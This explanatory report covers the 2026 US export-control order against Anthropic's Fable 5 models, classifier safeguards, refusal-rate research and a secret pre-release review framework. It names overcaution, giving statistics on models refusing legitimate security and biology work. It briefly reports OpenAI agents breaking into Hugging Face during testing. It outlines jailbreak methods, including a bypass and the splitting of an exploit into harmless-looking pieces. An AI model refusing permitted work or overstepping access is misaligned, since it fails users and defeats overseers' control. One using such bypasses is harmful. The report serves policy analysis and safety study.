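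A way around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why the order also restricted Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately lifted some of that model's safeguards for a small group of partners. The order makes more sense if officials also worried about who those partners were. The quarrel over the South Korean company, the security agency's earlier push for controls, and the list attached to the June 26 letter all fit that explanation. Others suspected the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that it was.

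### From statute to letter

The government's authority starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main source of power over dual-use items (civilian products that also have military uses). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which define what counts as an export and when an exporter needs a licence.

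An exporter can normally work out in advance whether it needs a licence by checking whether its product is on the regulations' list of controlled items, which gives each kind of item a classification number. Anthropic's models had faced no export restrictions before June 12, so BIS used an is-informed letter. Such a letter lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence from now on, without proposing a public rule and inviting comments.

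Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually to restrict sales to particular buyers. They often come before a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

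The other ground is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But a concern about Russian spies does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a British hospital, and the firm finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict all foreigners regardless of their country or purpose.

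The order as written left Americans free to use the models, so a Russian officer could pose as an American to get access. This weakens an argument the department could make, that only a worldwide rule would stop an officer who can pose as a customer in any country.

The deemed-export rule then extended the requirement to foreigners inside the United States. It applies to any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and most of the legal argument depends on what counts as a release.

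The letter affected all of Anthropic's customers but bypassed some of the usual checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval and that this one had no interagency review. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what facts supported the finding about military intelligence.

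### What did Anthropic export?

An export control has to apply to something that moves from one person to another. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says a control on an AI model might cover its weights, its dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. Each option would affect different people.

| What the control reaches | Whose access it restricts | How well existing law fits |
|---|---|---|
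| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them; anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Best, though not perfectly |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for controlled technical help | Arguable for each answer, weak as grounds for a full ban |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly |

Sending a model's weights abroad resembles sending blueprints abroad, since the recipient can then run the model. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and they control technology that relates to a controlled item. Mayer Brown sees a gap even for weights, because Lutnick never identified the item for which Anthropic's models were necessary.

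A control on weights would have affected the lab's foreign employees but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The actual order also covered the lab's foreign employees. They waited two weeks for an exemption, which applied only to Mythos 5.

**Dangerous answers.** Some of a model's answers might count as technology. The regulations already cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein argues that an answer explaining how to develop such software could count as information necessary for its development. One advantage of this theory is that the user clearly receives something.

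It supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. A Brazilian who asks Fable 5 to translate a menu gets nothing that the regulations control. To justify banning all access because of a few dangerous answers, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block those answers, which depends on the disputed bypass. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular outputs. Answers that nobody has asked for yet are at most potential access to technology, and BIS holds that potential access is not a release.

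Lutnick's order rests on the reading that any use of the running model counts as an export, which is the reading that fits the law worst. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote in late June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because the technology has to be revealed. People who use Fable 5 see its answers, but not its weights, source code or design.

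The department's best reply is that access to Fable 5 could resemble a slow release of the model itself, if a Chinese lab can copy much of what Fable 5 does by training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do this, which is known as distillation.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is not exact, since labs distil models on a large scale and distillation may yield much more than reverse-engineering object code. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so fear of it would justify a limit on bulk use far more easily than a ban on a Canadian asking one question.

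Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for published software, meaning software that has already spread widely. The Harvard essay describes this argument as plausible, and the First Amendment would lend it support because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. But it is in tension with the argument about release, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has published a model that users never receive.

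Other statutes would not have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions can cover some cloud services, as those against Russia do, but Congress has barred the Treasury from restricting "informational materials". An emergency order on communications technology deals mainly with imports.

### The rule that covered weights

The US government had already tried to control AI models through a published rule. In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Reaching that threshold would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second.

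Woodward and Rogoyski say the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under a US arms embargo faced near-total restrictions, and the rest could import only a limited amount of computing power. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

That month, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. BIS did not repeal the rule immediately but adopted a policy of not enforcing it. A new rule, described in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), formally rescinded it only on November 16, 2026. The classification may therefore still have been in the regulations in June, but Lutnick did not rely on it.

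The Diffusion Rule would not have given him what he wanted anyway, because it controlled model weights and did not stop someone in Paris from putting questions to a model in Virginia. It was otherwise better targeted than the June order. It applied the same threshold to every lab, announced that threshold in advance and treated Britain differently from Russia. Its weakness was that it relied on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to danger and doesn't measure how well a model can hack or how good its safeguards are.

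### The bill that would cover remote use

The June order falls in a gap in the 2018 Act, which does not list "remote access" among the activities that the Commerce Department can regulate. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, would add it alongside exports and transfers.

The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, when the commerce secretary has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition does not require the foreign person to be abroad, so it would seem to cover our Canadian programmer in Ohio if the server were in Virginia.

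Supporters were mainly thinking of chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which export controls on the chips did not prevent. The firm notes that cloud companies had planned for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export.

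The vote suggests that legislators did not believe the department already had this power. It does not prove that the department lacked it, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about an existing power, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot determine what a 2018 statute means. The bureau's own advice to companies is stronger evidence, since BIS was interpreting rules that it writes and enforces.

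The bill is not yet law. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and senators from both parties have sponsored a companion bill. The Senate had not passed the original bill by mid-November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

BIS found another way to deal with rented chips. Its rule of November 16 requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Shipping the chips is clearly an export. That method does not work for a hosted model, because Anthropic ships nothing to its users.

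Passing the bill would strengthen the legal basis for another order like the one in June, but the department would still have to show that a model is an item under its jurisdiction. The bill would also do little about the lack of published standards. It requires the secretary to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but the committees could not veto them, and the requirement would not cover an is-informed letter to one company, because such a letter is not a regulation.

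### A week in court

Legion, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, filed the first legal challenge in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and the company described the loss of Fable 5 as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised.

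Anthropic had a direct interest in the same argument and was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but in this case it chose to negotiate. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, had told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". But a lawsuit could have taken months, while rivals kept selling their models and Anthropic was preparing to go public. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in this position may get faster and better results by cooperating than by suing.

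Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended the immediate harm that Legion wanted a court to stop. He did not concede that the department had lacked the authority to impose them. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward with a new model. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June order.

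## How did the order change the safeguards users meet?

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, it had one important new safeguard, a classifier trained to block the technique the Amazon researchers had found. It also led to more blocks of harmless coding requests. Most of the other interruptions users complained about that summer began before the order. By September, Anthropic said Fable made fewer mistaken blocks than at its June launch.

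### From a score to a block

A classifier typically scores each request, for instance from 0 to 1, by how likely it is to be harmful. The lab chooses a threshold and blocks every request that scores above it. Suppose our programmer makes three requests, with invented scores: 0.05 for repairing a known flaw, 0.3 for searching the rest of the file for similar flaws, and 0.95 for writing an exploit. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the exploit request, but lowering it to 0.2 also blocks the search, even though she means no harm by it.

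Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage classifier system for Fable 5.1. First, a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe passes anything that looks related to hacking to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. SC Media reported the same design at the June launch, so it was not a response to the order.

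After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what the security classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
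| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Much of the low-risk category falls within the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Some attackers' requests look almost innocent, and a classifier that stops only obviously dangerous requests will miss them. With a wide margin, only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

Lowering the classifier's threshold widens the margin, which catches more attackers but also blocks more honest users. Retraining the classifier to tell the two groups apart can reduce both errors, but takes longer. Anthropic chose a wide margin at launch because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and improve the classifiers afterwards.

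### What a bypass can reach

The margin also affects how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifier but reaches only requests inside the margin, such as getting Fable 5 to look for ordinary flaws in our programmer's code. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, such as writing exploits for a single type of flaw. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each task.

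Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as minor. That rating fits the flaws the researchers found, since weaker models could find them too. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category. Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, so an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5. The demonstration may also have fallen short of a usable attack. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 permits an input that shows a flaw is real, but not a working exploit. Anthropic's account of the report does not include the code, so outsiders cannot tell whether the demonstration was a working exploit or only showed that the flaw was real.

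Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30, but Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during brief testing.

### The classifier added in June

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The lab said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle new ones.

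Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier produced more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Its list of benign uses includes debugging, so some of the people affected were not doing security work.

After the order, blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as security and biology requests had since June 9. Anthropic had initially hidden its limit on work towards rival frontier models, which it estimated affected about 0.03% of traffic. On June 11, the day before the order, it changed this so that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus, according to an announcement reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Anthropic admitted that hiding the limit had been "the wrong tradeoff".

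*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that a blocked request sent through Anthropic's API, the connection that other companies' software uses, failed unless the developer had switched on the fallback to Opus. An automated task could therefore stop halfway, whereas a person using Claude would have received a weaker answer.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable's return, users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The coding complaint matches Anthropic's warning about the new classifier. But Anthropic had blocked almost all biology from the start. Many users may not have noticed, since they had had Fable 5 for only three days before the shutdown.

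According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" both before and after the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applied the phrase only to the new safeguards, omitting the praise for the old ones. If the testers rated the old safeguards that highly, the new classifier seems unlikely to be a large improvement in overall protection. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and Anthropic provided no test results with it.

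### When is a stricter filter worth it?

The table uses the same invented case of a million requests, 100 of them harmful. It compares the earlier filter, which catches 99% of the harmful requests, with a stricter setting.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 3% | 99.9 | 0.1 | 29,997 |

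On average, the stricter setting blocks 0.9 more harmful requests and 19,998 more harmless ones, or roughly 22,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. It is worth it only if missing a harmful request does, on average, more than 22,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

If each false positive wastes a dollar of somebody's time, the average harmful request that gets through has to cause at least $22,000 of damage to justify the stricter setting. Most such requests would not lead to a successful attack. If one in a thousand did, that attack would have to cause about $22 million of damage. Shutting down a large hospital network might cost that much, but defacing a small shop's website would not.

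A false positive does less harm if a good fallback still gives the user an answer, but more if the blocked user is a defender who then leaves a flaw unrepaired. A block also prevents little damage if the attacker can get the same help from another model. According to Anthropic's evidence, this was true of the Amazon tasks, which makes the extra false positives from the June classifier hard to justify. They would be easier to defend if the same technique also worked on harder targets that only Fable 5 could handle.

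The calculation treats each request separately, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average. At 0.1% it would take 1,000, which would give the lab much more time to notice. In practice attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each block. Still, Anthropic's stated aim was to make any remaining universal jailbreak slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used it at scale.

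A lab also doesn't need to be equally strict about everything. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing what a request would contribute to an attack against its value for defence, while also considering how often legitimate users make such requests. Under that approach, debugging would get a lenient threshold, because even a low rate of mistaken refusals would interrupt many people. Ransomware could get a very strict one with little disruption to legitimate users.

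### How often do models turn away honest users?

The most realistic data on security work come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Refusals include answers too vague to act on. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of the error rates of models in 2026.

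The pattern of refusals is more likely to have lasted. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening systems (making them more difficult to break into), but none about analysing logs. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% from everyone else. That is frustrating for an honest defender, but attackers make the same claim, and a model that has only the text can't check it. Labs that verify accounts have more reason to trust it.

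Security researchers were already complaining about Fable 5 before the order. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who wrote that the model refused anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Outside testers measured the effect during the same few days, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results:

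- Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of tasks in its general index.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%.
- Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and security questions.

These rates are higher than Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, but they don't contradict it, because the tests contain far more science than ordinary conversations. The effect on scientists could be severe. On graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus answered the refused questions and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

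Nearly all of this friction probably came from the classifiers rather than the model's training. When Anthropic switched the classifiers off and asked harmless questions on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API and 0.59% on Claude's website. The questions covered 16 policy areas, so the result is only a rough guide to refusals in security and biology.

Labs differ widely in how often their models refuse biology requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. Each set of three prompts described the same task but changed the target, for example from a human protein to a tuberculosis protein to a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates include refusals of the riskier prompts, so they aren't false-positive rates. Even refusing the riskiest version may be a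 mistake, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment.

A better measure is how well a model distinguishes risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measure this with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six other models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at refusing risky prompts, so its additional refusals were mainly of harmless ones. Anthropic's biology blocks were therefore already indiscriminate a month before the order.

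*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that labs could set more precise limits on what models answer. Its benchmark sorts 542 prompts into three sets. Models should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts for all general users, answer 149 about dual-use research only for verified scientists, and always answer the other 144, some of which are deliberately close to dangerous subjects. A lab can apply the rule for the second set only if it knows who is asking.

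Safeguards can also block legitimate work while missing real threats. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), AI agents refused a significant share of routine research tasks and missed many of the biological threats hidden in other tasks. Their refusals depended on the wording of a request, so a suspicious keyword could stop a legitimate task while a hazard hidden in a protein file went unnoticed. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because refusals would still be based on the wrong evidence.

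### From July to Fable 5.2

Anthropic revised Fable's safeguards several times after the shutdown, and nearly every change loosened them.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Connection with the order |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with a wide safety margin, fallback to Opus 4.8 and notices | None; it came first |
| July 1 | New classifier, more false positives in coding | Direct |
| August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | None apparent |
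| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws; fewer security blocks | Eases the restriction added in July |
| November | Fable 5.2, with further cuts in both areas | None apparent |

For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. Users could now ask about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research. The order had concerned hacking, and Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow the biology blocks, so this change would very probably have happened without government involvement.

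In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, yet it reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, which moving a threshold alone could not have achieved. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer security blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. These figures count blocks in Anthropic's own tests and don't directly show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

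The loosening does not seem to have made Fable 5.1 easy to misuse. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking it and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers got one with help from a weaker model, mostly by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and having the other model assemble them. This is hard for a classifier to stop because no single request reveals the purpose. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results on their own.

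Of these changes, only the July classifier clearly traces back to the order, and even there the order may not be the only cause. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass before officials acted, so the lab would probably have responded anyway. But Anthropic regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work, so without government pressure it would have had little reason to accept more false positives in ordinary coding to block it. Those extra false positives are therefore the order's most likely effect on the safeguards.

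Anthropic soon relaxed the safeguards. Since September 1, it has let anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, but it still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers use more often because they lack the source code. When the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 before its release, an automated attacker got the model to find flaws in code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. The Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do much the same thing in June, but Anthropic's policy now allowed it.

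## How does review before release decide who gets a model first?

On June 2, President Trump signed an order under which officials can test a model before the lab releases it widely. This review affects who gets a new model first and how long everyone else waits, whereas the Commerce Department's June 12 letter took Fable 5 away from people who were already using it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of the review in June and July, before officials had written the rules. They finished the rules in August and have refused to publish them.

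### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to set up a voluntary process.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold | The three departments, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA |
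| Designation | A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| Government access | The lab gives officials the model for up to 30 days | The lab, which may decline |
| Trusted partners | Selected organisations get the model early | The lab and the government together |
| Wide release | Everyone else gets the model | The lab; the order requires no approval |

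The benchmark measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that hacked poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the tests are classified and the order contains no threshold, a lab has to ask whether its next model will be covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the answer comes from an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator.

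The order's 30 days come before the lab gives the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. If a lab planned to supply its partners on October 1, officials could have the model from September 1. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, so the public might get the model in mid-October or in December. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls longer than an entire product cycle.

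The partner stage is supposed to give defenders a head start. Section 2 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Our programmer probably wouldn't qualify as a partner, since she maintains software that hospitals use but doesn't run a hospital. She might still benefit if a partner found a flaw in her code and the clearinghouse told her about it before the model became public.

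Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The export controls on Anthropic contradicted the spirit of that clause, and the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of it. But the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, the lab could not sue them for breaking the order, though it might have a claim under another law.

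### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the action against Anthropic, and officials had already previewed its capabilities. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (which coordinates cybersecurity policy) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

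On Wednesday, June 24, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told his staff about the limited release the same day. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The preview began on Friday.

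OpenAI's public wording was milder. Its announcement referred to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that the lab only told officials who they were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company told Fortune it shared names and the government gave feedback. They also write that customers needed government clearance.

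An October 30 index of withheld government records supports Altman's version. It lists messages that officials sent to AI labs, starting on June 25, identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. If labs only had to notify the government, officials would not have needed to tell them which partners were cleared.

In the post announcing the preview, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The lab complied with the request because it thought that was the quickest way to a wide release. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. Axios reported that the administration gave its approval on July 7, after further testing. OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, 13 days after the planned launch.

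The government acted because of GPT-5.6's capabilities. A source told Axios that the model was "Mythos-like" and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that capable. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, and produced about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, however, Sol found flaws and some building blocks for an attack but did not assemble a complete working exploit on its own.

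The restriction also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. That suggests a narrower request could have held back only Sol. But general performance doesn't measure hacking ability, and OpenAI reported that all three models improved strongly at hacking when they had more time to reason. Officials may have had grounds to hold back the whole family, but they have not published any.

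It is uncertain what the 13-day delay achieved. OpenAI had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 chip hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and human testers were to continue for another two weeks. The preview also let the lab see how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. Testing and previewing are real uses for a delay, but OpenAI had been ready to launch without one. To show that the delay reduced risk, the government would have to point to a weakness that someone found and fixed in that time, and neither it nor OpenAI has published one.

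Review before release did our programmer little harm, because she still had GPT-5.5 and didn't lose a model she had built into her work. Fable's users, by contrast, lost access to theirs without warning for 19 days. A restriction before release is usually less disruptive than one after it, because customers don't yet rely on the model. They may also not notice what they are missing, which makes a long delay easier to impose.

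The case also reversed the purpose of the partner stage, which was to give defenders early access. Under the executive order, partners get a model before the lab would otherwise have released it, so nobody loses. OpenAI had a public launch ready, but officials limited the release to a list of partners and made everyone else wait.

### The framework nobody may photograph

A White House official said the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On August 4, officials presented the final text at the White House to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios found that even the companies in the room were essentially relying on memory. Everything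 the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended or heard from someone who did.

The framework reportedly covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes a narrower test, based on state-of-the-art performance on hacking benchmarks, which would leave out abilities in biology.

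Under both versions, whether a model needs review depends on what rival models can do. A model that needed review in August might not need it in December if better ones had come out, even though it could break into a hospital's computers just as easily. That fits Hoefer's incremental-risk theory of control, but not the capability-based one. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be covered, and thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not be.

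The review seems to work as follows. A lab submits a model as close to its release version as possible and keeps it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies then examine it for up to 30 days. According to Axios, the lab's own employees have only limited access during that time.

That last rule restricts people inside the lab, which nothing in the GPT-5.6 case did. Models can do damage before they are released. During internal testing that involved an unreleased model, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for regulating AI had often neglected such internal use. But if labs submit models that are nearly ready for launch, the rule may come too late to help much, because staff may already have used them for weeks or months.

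The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. It adds that participating labs may face more probing questions about their training data and model design.

According to Axios, the framework also includes no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release. The Hugging Face break-in was such an incident. The public might therefore never learn of a similar one, even if the model involved was under government review at the time.

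### Why open-weight models are exempt

The framework leaves out open-weight models from both American and Chinese labs. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies this at the August 4 meeting.

The exemption may change little for Chinese models. A voluntary American programme gives officials no power over Moonshot, and Hoefer, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3. Officials would need another tool, and some in Washington have considered restricting open-weight models.

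The exemption is harder to defend for American labs. Nobody can recall published weights, so the government's only good opportunity to find a dangerous ability and act on it is in the days before publication. With a hosted model, officials can still act after release, as they did with Fable 5. On technical grounds alone, the case for review is therefore stronger for open-weight models. Anthropic's Amodei wanted mandatory review of both kinds.

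The main counterargument is that open models are useful, including for security. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that they have a "tremendous role" and that the administration wants to support American ones. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argues that they strengthen AI's security and long-term development. A strict review could also make Chinese labs, which would ignore it, the main suppliers of open models. That argument is strongest for models well behind the frontier, but a review aimed at exceptional hacking ability would not cover those.

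The exemption spares smaller labs a wait that their larger competitors face, but they disagree about whether it helps them. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because those look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. They had little chance to ask because officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026).

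### What the lawsuit revealed

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also wanted to know which companies take part and what law the framework is based on (Protect Democracy (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks. The writer and AI critic Gary Marcus saw the pages and found almost everything blacked out except the names of two science officials (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

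On October 30 the government withheld everything else it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in total. It did have to supply an index that describes each one, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

| Record | Length | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 pages | The final rules are short |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 pages | The government cites it as the record on the framework's legal authority |
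| 28 messages to AI labs, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | Officials cleared partners repeatedly, over nearly three months |

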